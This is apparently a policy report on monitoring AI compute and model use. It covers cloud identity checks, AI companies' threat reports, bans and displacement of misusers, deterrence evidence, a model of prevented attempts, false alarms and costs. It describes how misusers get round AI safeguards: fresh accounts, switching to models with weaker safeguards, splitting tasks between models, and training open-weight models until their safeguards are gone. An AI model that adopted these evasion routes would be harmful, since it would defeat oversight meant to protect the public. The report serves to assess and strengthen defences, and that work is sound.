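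A state laboratory would probably choose a private cluster anyway, because it has the money and would not want a foreign company to be able to switch off its machines. The customers most likely to leave cloud providers are therefore the ones that governments most want to find, while a legitimate start-up will complete the checks and stay.

Moving from rented chips to smuggled ones takes time, however. A military laboratory that could have rented 29,000 chips next month may need years to buy that many through smugglers and build somewhere to put them. That delay could make identity checks worthwhile even if they displaced every such customer.

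### Privacy and practical objections

The 2024 proposal drew strong objections from the industry. The i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies, warned of harm to businesses, security and users who value privacy in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal but argued in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed rules would be ineffective.

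These were reasonable complaints about a rule that would have made providers identify foreigners renting a single cheap server, but they are much weaker objections to a rule with a high threshold. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a web-hosting company with no advanced chips would have no obligations, and a student in Brazil could rent a server without showing a passport.

How much privacy the largest customers lose depends on what the provider has to find out. A provider can count a customer's operations without seeing its code or data, but it cannot easily confirm what the customer says the compute is for. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to inspect a customer's work. Egan and Heim want more research on ways for customers to prove what they have done without revealing their code or data.

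The 2024 proposal also called for information about security breaches and details of the model. Allison and Triolo expected cloud companies to rely on their customers for much of this information. A dishonest customer could lie, so the most sensitive part of the report would have been the least reliable. It would be better to collect less information and verify it.

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are more doubtful than Egan and Heim. They note ITIF's objection that identity checks conflict with privacy law, and write that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether oversight through the cloud is commercially, technically and legally feasible. Google is one of the largest cloud providers, so some caution about their view is reasonable. Their doubts mostly concern monitoring for misuse by people running finished models, which is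 much harder than noticing a $140 million order.

Foreign governments have a different worry. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". A French company could reasonably object to telling the US government when it plans to train its next model, and the French government could reasonably object to a foreign power being able to close that company's account.

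Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could report to their own governments, which would then share selected information under agreed rules. Cloud companies would confirm only that a report had been made. This would meet much of the French objection and might lead more countries to join. But it would add a step between the provider that sees a suspicious order and the official who can stop it, so the governments would need to agree in advance on how quickly they must pass on warnings.

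## Does monitoring AI users stop misuse or send it to other models?

Monitoring stops some misuse and sends some to other models. If software refuses a dangerous request immediately, the user gets no help from that model and may have to settle for a weaker one. If the company notices the misuse only weeks later and closes the account, the user may already have finished the work, and can return within days. The effect of a refusal or a ban depends largely on the best model the user can still use.

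A company that runs its own model can read both the question and the answer, unlike a cloud provider, so it can see misuse much better. It can't see what users do if they switch to a model it doesn't run.

### How companies watch their users

The first check is usually a classifier, a program that scores requests and answers for signs of prohibited content. If the score is high enough, the classifier can block an answer while the user is still waiting. Staff investigate the more worrying accounts afterwards. *Threat Intelligence* describes this process at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Investigators establish what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who the user is. They ban the accounts involved and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Some of their leads come from outside partners and public sources.

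According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company also shares intelligence with authorities and other AI companies when it thinks this is appropriate. It can require users to prove their identity if an account shows signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. For the most advanced biology, Anthropic has concluded that filters are not enough and that only approved users should have access. A drug developer and a weapons programme can ask the same question about a toxin, so the company needs to know who is asking.

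In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models, and finds commercial versions of 15 of them in production. That rating covers only whether the technology exists. Ansari considers none of the 20 adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

#### Blocking now or reading the logs later

Blocking an answer resembles active camera monitoring, while storing a log resembles passive monitoring. Some misuse is over before anyone could read the log. One user had Claude draft a complete grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. A criminal group went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. An investigator who opened the logs the next morning could have documented both cases but would have been too late to interrupt them.

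Blocking has the opposite weakness, because it judges a small piece of the activity at a time. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of a normal role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. A Russian buyer of military and civilian goods was similarly hard to spot, because each request for a quote or a supplier's address was ordinary. To catch cases like these, a company has to keep records of conversations and compare them.

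Suspending an account during a session is a compromise between the two. The company acts when enough warning signs have accumulated, even if no single request deserved a refusal. It needs software or staff that can decide within minutes, and a mistake locks a lawful user out of the whole service instead of denying them one answer.

### What the threat reports found

Anthropic's latest report covers activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows how far some of the projects had got.

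| Activity | Progress before the ban | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Research on making the chikungunya virus more harmful | Classifiers blocked every request about the original grant proposal | The operator of the platform the researchers used was back within days |
| Research on adapting bird flu to mammals | Several weeks and thousands of messages, all on Anthropic's weakest models | Anthropic used the case to improve its safeguards |
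| About 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little engagement | Anthropic published details so that other companies could act |
| Guided rockets in Yemen | A test firing, which apparently failed | The group kept simulation tools that do not need Claude |
| A phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | The customer had deployed it | The system is still running |

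The delay before Anthropic acted ranged from none to several weeks or more. A lone hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations in a month-long campaign. A Russian team began work on a swarm of attack drones in mid-May, so Anthropic must have caught it within about three and a half months. It would be useful for Anthropic to publish the typical delay, which outsiders can't calculate because Anthropic rarely gives both the start of an operation and the date of the ban.

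Most of these bans therefore interrupted unfinished work, and some came too late to do even that. Mali's surveillance system covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs AI models on the agency's own computers. Anthropic concedes that closing the consultant's account stopped his design work but not the surveillance.

OpenAI's reports contain a similar mixture. In August 2026 the company banned a Cambodian scam network's accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The same month it closed the accounts behind a fake Israeli think tank that promoted Russian views. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the campaign's audience as relatively small.

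Propaganda often fails even when the authorities don't intervene, so the bans may not explain these small audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes posts from a single AI-generated batch, some of which got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none. OpenAI's investigators think the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

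#### The cases nobody reports

Threat reports include only the misuse that companies caught. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many it missed, or how many people never tried because they expected to be caught. The cases Anthropic describes in detail are even less representative, since it chooses the most notable and novel ones.

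Outside tips give some idea of what Anthropic's own systems miss. Two of the nine influence operations in its report were investigated after a tip, one from researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and the other from OpenAI. Anthropic might eventually have found both operations without the tips.

With more tips, companies could estimate the total using a method that biologists use to count fish. If the company finds A operations by itself, outsiders independently find B operations on the same service, and C appear on both lists, then

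estimated total = A × B / C

Suppose the company finds 60 operations, outsiders find 20, and 15 are on both lists. The estimated total is 80. The lists contain 65 different operations, so about 15 remain undetected. The estimate is probably too low, because clumsy operations are likely to be on both lists and careful ones on neither, but it would still be better than counting bans.

### Warning banners on hacked computers

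No AI company has published a randomised test of whether monitoring deters misuse. The nearest evidence comes from honeypots, computers that researchers set up to be attacked so that they can watch what intruders do. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, put honeypots on the network of a large American university. Only some of the computers displayed a banner once an intruder had broken in. It warned that unauthorised use was illegal, that the system recorded activity, and that the evidence might go to the police.

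They ran the experiment twice, first with 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, then with 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. The banner made intruders' visits significantly shorter, but it did not make them leave immediately or come back less often. On repeat visits, the banner shortened visits less on computers with fast internet connections, which are more useful to an attacker. The simple model of deterrence would predict this, since it takes a bigger threat to deter someone who has more to gain.

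Wilson, Maimon and colleagues tested a banner that told intruders only that the system was under surveillance in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2015). They measured whether intruders typed any commands, a closer measure of harm than the length of a visit. The banner made commands less likely in longer first visits. On later visits, its effect depended on whether anyone had typed commands on that computer before. The researchers called this modest support for deterrence.

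In a third analysis, *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (2017), Testa, Maimon and colleagues separated intruders who had gained full control of the computer from those who had not. The warning made intruders without full control less likely to enter commands, but it had no detectable effect on those with full control. If skill or commitment explains the difference, warnings will be least effective against the people who can do the most damage.

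Honeypots differ from AI services, so this result could overstate or understate how much monitoring would deter AI misuse. Many intrusions are carried out by automated scripts, which a warning can't deter, so the effect on people who read the banner may be larger than the average. But the researchers could not see what intruders did after leaving. Someone who left a monitored computer early may have used the time on an unmonitored one. Intruders who returned repeatedly without consequences also had good reason to doubt the banner.

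An AI company could run a much better study by taking accounts with borderline warning signs, showing a randomly chosen half of them a notice that staff may review their conversations, and comparing what each half does over the next month. If several companies joined in, they could also check whether the warned users turned up on other services. The company would have to leave out accounts that seemed to pose a serious danger, because it should suspend those immediately.

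### When police close websites that sell attacks

Closing an account resembles closing an illegal website, and researchers have measured what happens after police close one. The best studies concern "booters", websites that charge a small fee to knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action.

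Court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, even when widely publicized. Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, while broader action reduced them for longer. When a large hacking forum shut the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI seized several sites at once and charged some of the people behind them, and attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

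A cheaper measure may have worked as well. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that using one was a crime. During the campaign, attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets kept rising. The comparison covers only two countries, but it suggests that a warning can work if people see it before they commit to using a booter.

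*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation with two waves of site seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day. But the returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors, and attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% for about six weeks. All the sites seized in the second wave came back, typically within two days, and that wave had little effect on attacks.

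So closing a booter can have an effect even if it quickly returns, because it needs customers who can find and trust it, and it loses many of them whenever it moves. An ordinary banned user needs only one working account, so a ban should disrupt that person less. The exception is someone who supplies AI access to many others, as the operator in the chikungunya case did for dozens of life scientists. Banning such a supplier disrupts all of the customers at once, and some may not follow to the new service.

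### What a banned user can do next

#### Open another account

The simplest way around a ban is to open another account. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban.

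If an account lasts L days before the company closes it, and the user needs R days to get another, then the user has access for this share of the time:

L / (L + R)

If a company takes 30 days to ban a misuser who then returns in three days, the misuser has access 91% of the time, so the bans barely hinder them. Banning the misuser after three days instead reduces this to 50%, as does extending the time needed to return to 30 days, perhaps with a strict identity check. Doing both reduces it to 9%. These figures are invented, but they show how a company can issue many bans while misuse continues almost uninterrupted.

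They also suggest that bans alone deter very little. For someone who can return in three days, the penalty is about three days' work, so even certain detection would hardly deter a person who expected to gain much more than that. Referral to the police could make the penalty much larger for offenders who live where the police will act, but it wouldn't threaten the many people in Anthropic's report who seem to work for their own governments.

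Refusals partly avoid this problem, because a new account faces the same classifier as the old one. But they are not always reliable. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user but was less consistent with the rest of his work. Anthropic also admits that Claude complied over many sessions in one Chinese surveillance operation, without intervention.

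#### Try another company

Chinese AI developers have used Claude on a huge scale for distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's answers. One of them, Zhipu, wanted to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model. After Fable's safeguards spoiled its attempts, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose those models expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

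After the ban in the chikungunya case, the operator changed the platform to automatically send biology questions to more permissive models, without trying Claude first. Work on the virus continued. Claude still helped to edit the results, which suggests that the users had split their work between models according to what each would help with.

These users had the same advantage as the car thieves in Mexico, who knew which car models carried a tracker. A user who is refused learns which AI model blocks the request and can easily ask another. Silent monitoring is harder for users to detect, but if it only produces logs, they still get the help before anyone can act on them.

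AI companies can make switching to another model less useful by warning each other about misuse. Anthropic found a political campaign in Kenya because OpenAI had told it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT. The campaign had reached hardly anyone, so this was a small success, but the same kind of warning could help catch more dangerous users if the company they switch to takes part.

#### Manage without

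Some projects barely need the model that refused to help. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit progress reports, and OpenAI learned from them that the campaign had apparently gone ahead anyway. The wider programme employed at least hundreds of people and ran mostly Chinese AI models on its own computers.

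In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a similar case, a Russian operation that had set up a research centre in Latin America as a front. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published was original work by local staff, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Closing the ChatGPT accounts took away a useful tool but left the organisation intact.

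The Chinese case also shows that a company can refuse a request and still learn what the user is doing by leaving the account open. If OpenAI had banned the user after the first refusal, it would probably never have seen the progress reports. Letting a suspect continue is defensible when the remaining requests are harmless, such as editing a memo, and somebody is reading them, but it would be reckless if the suspect were working on a pathogen.

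### How much the capability gap matters

As a last resort, the user can run an open-weight model with no company monitoring them. Renting eight chips for a month would cost about $11,500 at the price assumed earlier, which a criminal group could afford and a state could afford easily. Some open-weight models also refuse dangerous requests, but Ansari points out that further training can remove a model's built-in safeguards.

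Raschka estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

The gap limits what monitoring can achieve. Suppose that a new closed model makes some kind of attack possible for the first time, and that an open-weight model can do the same g months later. If there would be m attacks a month without monitoring, and monitoring shuts out a share s of the attackers, then

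attacks prevented = m × s × g

With ten attacks a month and 60% of attackers shut out, a seven-month gap prevents 42 attacks and a three-month gap prevents 18. When the gap ends, those attackers can use the open-weight model, so monitoring the closed one prevents few further attacks of this kind. The delay is worth more than the attacks it prevents directly if defenders use it well, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws that the new model could exploit. Each new generation of closed models also starts a new delay.

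Open-weight models have long been able to do easier tasks, such as flirting on a dating app or rewriting a news story in 20 languages, so a fraudster who is cut off from the best model loses very little. Monitoring is most valuable where the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones can't.

The bird flu case is the best example of that. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher away from its stronger models, and the company estimates that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, and nobody can rerun the project with a better model to check. Still, it is plausible that the researcher, displaced to weaker models, got much less help.

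The benefit of monitoring depends on the gap between the monitored model and the best model the user can still reach, which may not be an open-weight one. If a rival company's closed model is one month behind and will answer the same questions, g is one month, however far behind the open-weight models are. One careless company can therefore remove most of the benefit of every other company's monitoring.

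Users can also make up part of the gap with extra computing. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open-weight model from Alibaba that matched OpenAI's much stronger reasoning model, o3-mini, by generating many attempts at each problem and combining them. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Both comparisons involve older models and standard tests, and the method may work less well in a laboratory or a real break-in, but a patient attacker may still be less than three months behind.

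Monitoring can also widen the gap if it blocks distillation, which is one way that weaker models catch up. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to distillation by Alibaba, and says Alibaba used the results to train several versions of its Qwen models. It accuses the maker of Kimi of doing the same. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, and it isn't clear how far behind they would be without distillation. If distillation saves them two months, blocking it would lengthen a three-month gap to five, and every refusal and ban for other kinds of misuse would be worth about two-thirds more.

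## How large a benefit should be expected, and which design choices change it most?

A monitoring regime with people ready to respond might prevent about one in six of the dangerous attempts it targets, and one that only stores records might prevent about one in forty. Both figures come from a simple model with made-up inputs, so neither is a forecast. The model is more useful for comparing designs, and it suggests that wider coverage and a faster response would prevent more attempts than extra deterrence would.

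### A model of prevented attempts

Suppose that people, companies or states make N attempts a year at something forbidden, such as diverting a shipment of chips or using an AI model to plan an attack. A share c of these attempts takes place where the monitor can observe it. Monitoring deters a share δ of the covered attempts, but a share s of the deterred ones moves somewhere unwatched and succeeds there. The monitor notices each remaining covered attempt with probability d, and someone then stops it in time with probability r. The total is

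prevented attempts = N × c × [δ(1 − s) + (1 − δ) × d × r]

In the bracket, the term before the plus sign counts attempts that people abandon for good, and the term after it those that somebody interrupts. The table compares two regimes, each facing 100 attempts, with 60% coverage, a 50% chance of noticing a covered attempt and 30% displacement. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Active monitoring | Passive monitoring |
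|---|---|---|
| Covered attempts deterred (δ) | 15% | 2% |
| Chance of stopping a noticed attempt in time (r) | 40% | 5% |
| Attempts abandoned for good | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Attempts interrupted | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Total prevented | 16.5 | 2.3 |

Most of the gap comes from the response. If the passive regime raised only r, to 40%, it would prevent 12.6 attempts. If it raised only δ, to 15%, it would prevent 7.6. In practice the two probably rise together, because a visible response deters people, as the Newark trial suggests.

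The next table starts from the active regime and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Prevented if halved | Prevented if raised by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 60% | 8.3 | 24.8 |
| Chance of noticing (d) | 50% | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| Chance of stopping in time (r) | 40% | 11.4 | 21.6 |
| Deterrence (δ) | 15% | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| Displacement (s) | 30% | 17.9 | 15.2 |

Coverage matters most because it multiplies the effect of everything else. Noticing misuse and stopping it affect the benefit equally, so a regulator should improve whichever is cheaper to improve. If a company has excellent classifiers but only three overworked investigators, expanding its capacity to investigate is probably cheaper.

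Extra deterrence achieves less than one might expect. Some deterred attempts move elsewhere, and the regime would have interrupted some of the others anyway. Each additional deterred attempt therefore adds only

(1 − s) − d × r = 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

to the total. If displacement rose above 80%, this number would turn negative, and scaring people away would be worse than letting them try and catching some of them. That is an argument for quiet monitoring where users can switch services easily, provided that someone can act before the harm is done. Hiding which targets are protected, as LoJack did in the United States, reduces displacement without giving up deterrence.

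The total changes greatly when all the inputs change together. With 30% coverage, a 25% chance of noticing, a 20% chance of stopping, 5% deterrence and 50% displacement, an active regime prevents about two attempts in 100. With 90% coverage, an 80% chance of noticing, a 70% chance of stopping, 30% deterrence and 15% displacement, it prevents about 58. Nobody has the data to rule out either extreme for AI.

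### Why the camera results cannot supply the deterrence figure

The values of 15% and 2% for δ match the pooled falls in crime under active and passive cameras. They are convenient starting points, but the camera studies did not measure δ.

The 15% fall is the net change in recorded crime in a watched area, so it already reflects the cameras' blind spots, the arrests they led to and some of the crimes that operators interrupted. The model counts these effects separately, so using 15% for δ allows for blind spots twice and counts part of the benefit twice. The 15% also leaves out offences that moved across town.

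If the 15% is instead the whole effect on covered activity, the active regime would prevent nine attempts, or 6.3 if 30% of those nine moved elsewhere. Both estimates are well below 16.5. They may be too low for monitoring by a cloud provider, which can cut off a customer far more easily than a camera operator can stop a mugging. For smugglers who expect to make millions, they may be too high.

The total doesn't depend much on δ. Cutting δ from 15% to 6%, roughly the effect of active cameras outside Britain after the earlier correction, lowers the total only from 16.5 to 13.8. Coverage and response matter more, but camera studies are little help with either, because both depend on the market for chips and on how quickly particular companies and agencies act.

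### Attempts that return, and attempts that matter most

In the model, nobody whose attempt is interrupted tries again. That assumption is reasonable when customs officers have seized the chips, but much less so when an account has been closed. If half the people whose attempts were interrupted came back and succeeded, the active regime would prevent 11.4 attempts instead of 16.5. Identity checks that keep banned users from returning could therefore help as much as a better classifier.

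A more serious problem is that the model counts every attempt equally. Suppose that ten of the 100 attempts come from highly capable groups, and that each of those ten would do 100 times as much damage as an ordinary attempt. Suppose also that the monitor covers 59 of the 90 ordinary attempts but only one of the ten, because the other nine use the groups' own hardware. Coverage is still 60% and the regime still prevents 16.5 attempts, but it now prevents only about 4% of the damage.

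A regulator should therefore ask what share of the most dangerous activity a scheme covers, even if that share may be low. Covering three capable groups instead of one would do more good than covering every remaining ordinary attempt.

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some of that extra coverage. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for checking a wide range of claims about AI projects, and both have a long history in other fields. If a secret project employs 100 people and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A government could greatly lower that chance by threatening its staff, and colleagues' decisions are not really independent. Still, a whistleblower can expose a site that no tracker or cloud record covers.

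Other designs make a violation difficult whether or not anyone would notice it. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data with the outside. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but an external link only fast enough to send text to users. The group could run a finished model but could not usefully join a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to visit to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

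### False alarms

Very few customers are dangerous, so even an accurate screen will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose that a provider has 100,000 customers, ten of whom are dangerous. Its screen catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alerts = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The provider gets about 1,009 alerts, of which fewer than 1% are genuine. One dangerous customer passes the screen.

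Government agencies faced this problem when they used lie detectors to screen their staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), from the US National Academies, considers a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. It assumes a test more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. A threshold that catches eight of the spies also implicates 1,598 loyal employees. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms to 39 but catches only two of the spies.

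Improving the test helps less than one might hope. The number of false alarms for each dangerous person caught is

f(1 − b) / (t × b)

where b is the share of people who are dangerous, t is the share of them that the test catches, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. As the National Research Council found, b usually matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold. The ratio is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is dangerous than when half are. For this reason, a polygraph can be useful with a handful of suspects and nearly useless for screening a whole laboratory.

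AI companies have the same difficulty. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note that most flags fall on harmless activity because real misuse is rare. They also stress that a flag is useless if it comes too late to act on.

#### Narrowing the search

Screening works better when it is limited to customers who already look unusual. Suppose another warning sign, such as an unexplained jump in computing use, picks out 1,000 customers, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. The same screen would then produce about seven true alerts and ten false ones. The provider would miss one or two more dangerous customers than if it screened everyone, but investigators could take every alert seriously.

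This is the appeal of combining computing bursts with content flags, as Goemans and colleagues suggest for cloud providers. They would exempt activity that fits a verified customer's known purpose. The exemption matters because the calculation assumes that the two signs are unrelated among innocent customers, but a vaccine laboratory could easily trigger both in the same week.

Exact matching avoids much of the problem. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), 12,614 of the company's 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation in the first half of 2026 came from comparing files with known illegal images. Only 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images. Monitors can match chip serial numbers and blacklisted companies' registration numbers in a similar way, but no equivalent list exists for new weapons projects.

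#### What an alert should lead to

A thousand false alarms are tolerable if an investigator can check each one in two hours, since the total is about 2,000 hours, a little more than one employee's working year. If the screen produced a thousand alerts every month, the company would need about 13 investigators, which a large company could still afford. But if every alert closed an account automatically, a thousand innocent customers would lose a service their business may depend on.

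The polygraph committee recommended using a failed screening test only as a reason to investigate further, never to act against an employee. It noted that doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have a more accurate follow-up test, while polygraph examiners do not. An AI company is somewhere in between, because it can ask a biologist for proof of employment but can't easily check what she intends to do with an answer.

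For misuse that takes seconds, the best compromise is probably to let software take small, reversible steps, such as refusing one answer or pausing one job, and to have people decide on bans and referrals.

### Rare and irreversible harm

Even a small reduction in the probability of an attack that killed a million people could justify a large cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method that American agencies use to assess safety rules. The agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head.

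How much a country should spend also depends on what the money achieves. Jones' basic condition is

spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

With deliberately low inputs, this gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%. The first 0.01 is the effectiveness of spending, meaning that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. The second is the assumed 1% risk of extinction, and 180 is the approximate value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is worthwhile, even for people who care nothing about future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP would be nearly $300 billion a year.

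The same reasoning can make a modest monitoring regime appear worth far more than it costs. Suppose there is a 1% chance over the next decade of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, eliminating the risk would be worth $100 billion. If monitoring stopped such an attack as often as it stops attempts in the model, the active regime would be worth $16.5 billion and the passive one $2.3 billion.

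These values assume that the monitor covers the same share of mass murderers as of everyone else. If it covers only 10% of the people capable of such an attack, the active regime is worth about $2.8 billion and the passive one less than $400 million. A passive regime that cost $1 billion over the decade would pass the test with equal coverage but fail it with 10% coverage.

Jones' argument has the same weak point. He finds that a country should spend nothing if the risk is low and the measures do little to reduce it. Under his baseline assumptions, his formula gives zero spending if a year's GDP would remove less than roughly 15% of the risk that money could remove. Multiplying a terrible outcome by a small probability can justify almost any programme if nobody checks whether the programme works.

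The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that a counterterrorism programme must meet a more demanding standard than "it's better than doing nothing". The same standard seems right for monitoring AI, because the money and attention could go to something else. Goemans and colleagues point to controls on the physical supply chain, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A customer can't avoid those controls by switching to an open-weight AI model.

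#### Evidence that arrives afterwards

For most crimes, a record made today can prevent harm later. If a fraudster cheats 1,000 people over a year, investigators have plenty of time to use evidence from the first 100 victims to protect the rest. A log of an engineered pandemic would be far less useful, because nobody could undo the release and the people responsible might not attempt another.

The log would still have some value. It might show which pathogen the attackers had started from, which could help vaccine developers, and it might prevent retaliation against the wrong country. A government that expects investigators to identify it may also decide not to attack. But this works only if other countries believe the evidence and can punish that government, and it won't deter a small group that doesn't care about getting caught.

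For the worst harms, a monitoring regime should spend most of its money on detecting and stopping attempts. Storing records long-term is easier to justify for repeated offences such as fraud and chip smuggling, where investigators get another chance to catch the offender.

### What monitoring costs

Most of the direct cost is staff, because software can screen a request for a fraction of a cent but a person has to investigate an account. Budgets should therefore start from the number of alerts staff can resolve in time. CSET's simulation compared the cost of detecting a diverted chip by different methods, but preventing a diversion also requires paying for the response.

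#### Lawful users

Anthropic's figures give some idea of the effects on lawful users.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold. About 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in each period, so the rise in overturned bans came partly from appeals succeeding more often. Anthropic doesn't explain the change in these figures. Its systems may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

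The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because some people who were wrongly banned will have opened an account with another company instead of appealing. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is very likely too high, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Most of the bans presumably had nothing to do with dangerous misuse, because users are also banned for breaches such as using Claude from an unsupported country.

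Other lawful users leave before anything happens to them. The polygraph committee worried that false alarms would drive good people out of national security work or discourage them from applying. A biosecurity researcher who expects a ban may likewise move to an unmonitored open-weight model. The monitored company loses a customer, and society may lose some useful work if the other model is worse.

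#### Privacy

Searching a large database for a few dangerous people requires looking at the records of many harmless ones. The National Research Council accepted this in its counterterrorism report, but considered it much more intrusive to infer what people intend than to assess what they can do, because investigators have to infer intent from things like what people read and whom they talk to.

Counting a customer's chips shows what the customer is capable of, while reading prompts is mostly a way to look for intent. This is a good reason to use compute records where they are sufficient, although they cannot show whether a customer is running a weapons programme or a vaccine laboratory.

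Governments may also find new uses for the data. The counterterrorism report notes that officials could extend airline screening to people with overdue taxes or child support. A database of AI prompts would be even more tempting to reuse, because people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. The law could forbid other uses, but the report acknowledges that many people would find a limit on collection more reassuring, because officials can break a rule about use more easily. Logging every employee who opens a record and having outsiders audit the log would at least make abuse easier to discover.

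#### False confidence

A weak regime can do harm if people think it is strong. If passive monitoring prevents 2.3 attempts in 100, but managers who believe it works close a security team that was preventing five in 100, more attempts will succeed than before.

The polygraph committee thought that screening probably deterred some spies because the spies believed it worked, and that a reputation for high accuracy would strengthen this effect. But the same reputation could persuade officials to relax other precautions. If an export control agency exaggerated the power of chip tracking, it might deter a few smugglers, but it would also mislead the legislators who decide whether to fund investigators.

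### Testing a regime when violations are rare and hidden

A staged rollout, in which some customers or countries get monitoring before others, would be a weak test of monitoring's effect on rare events. Even if a regulator knew about all 100 attempts a year and applied active monitoring to a randomly chosen half of the market, it would expect about 50 successful attempts in the unmonitored half and 42 in the monitored half. Chance often produces a gap that large. The regulator would need more than ten years of data to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

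Displacement into the unmonitored half would also make the benefit look larger than it is. A staged rollout is still worthwhile for measuring common outcomes, such as incomplete identity documents, unexplained failures of location checks and the loss of lawful customers.

#### Planted cases

Planted cases, such as false identity documents sent to a cloud provider, are the best test of detection and response. For usage monitoring, testers could give an AI model a dangerous project split into harmless-looking requests. The staff who handle alerts should not know which cases are tests.

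The counterterrorism report suggests adding invented cases and records of past plots, such as the September 2001 attacks, to large databases. Finding the known cases is a minimum requirement, because future attackers may behave differently. An AI company could similarly replay old misuse campaigns with the details changed and have outside experts invent new ones.

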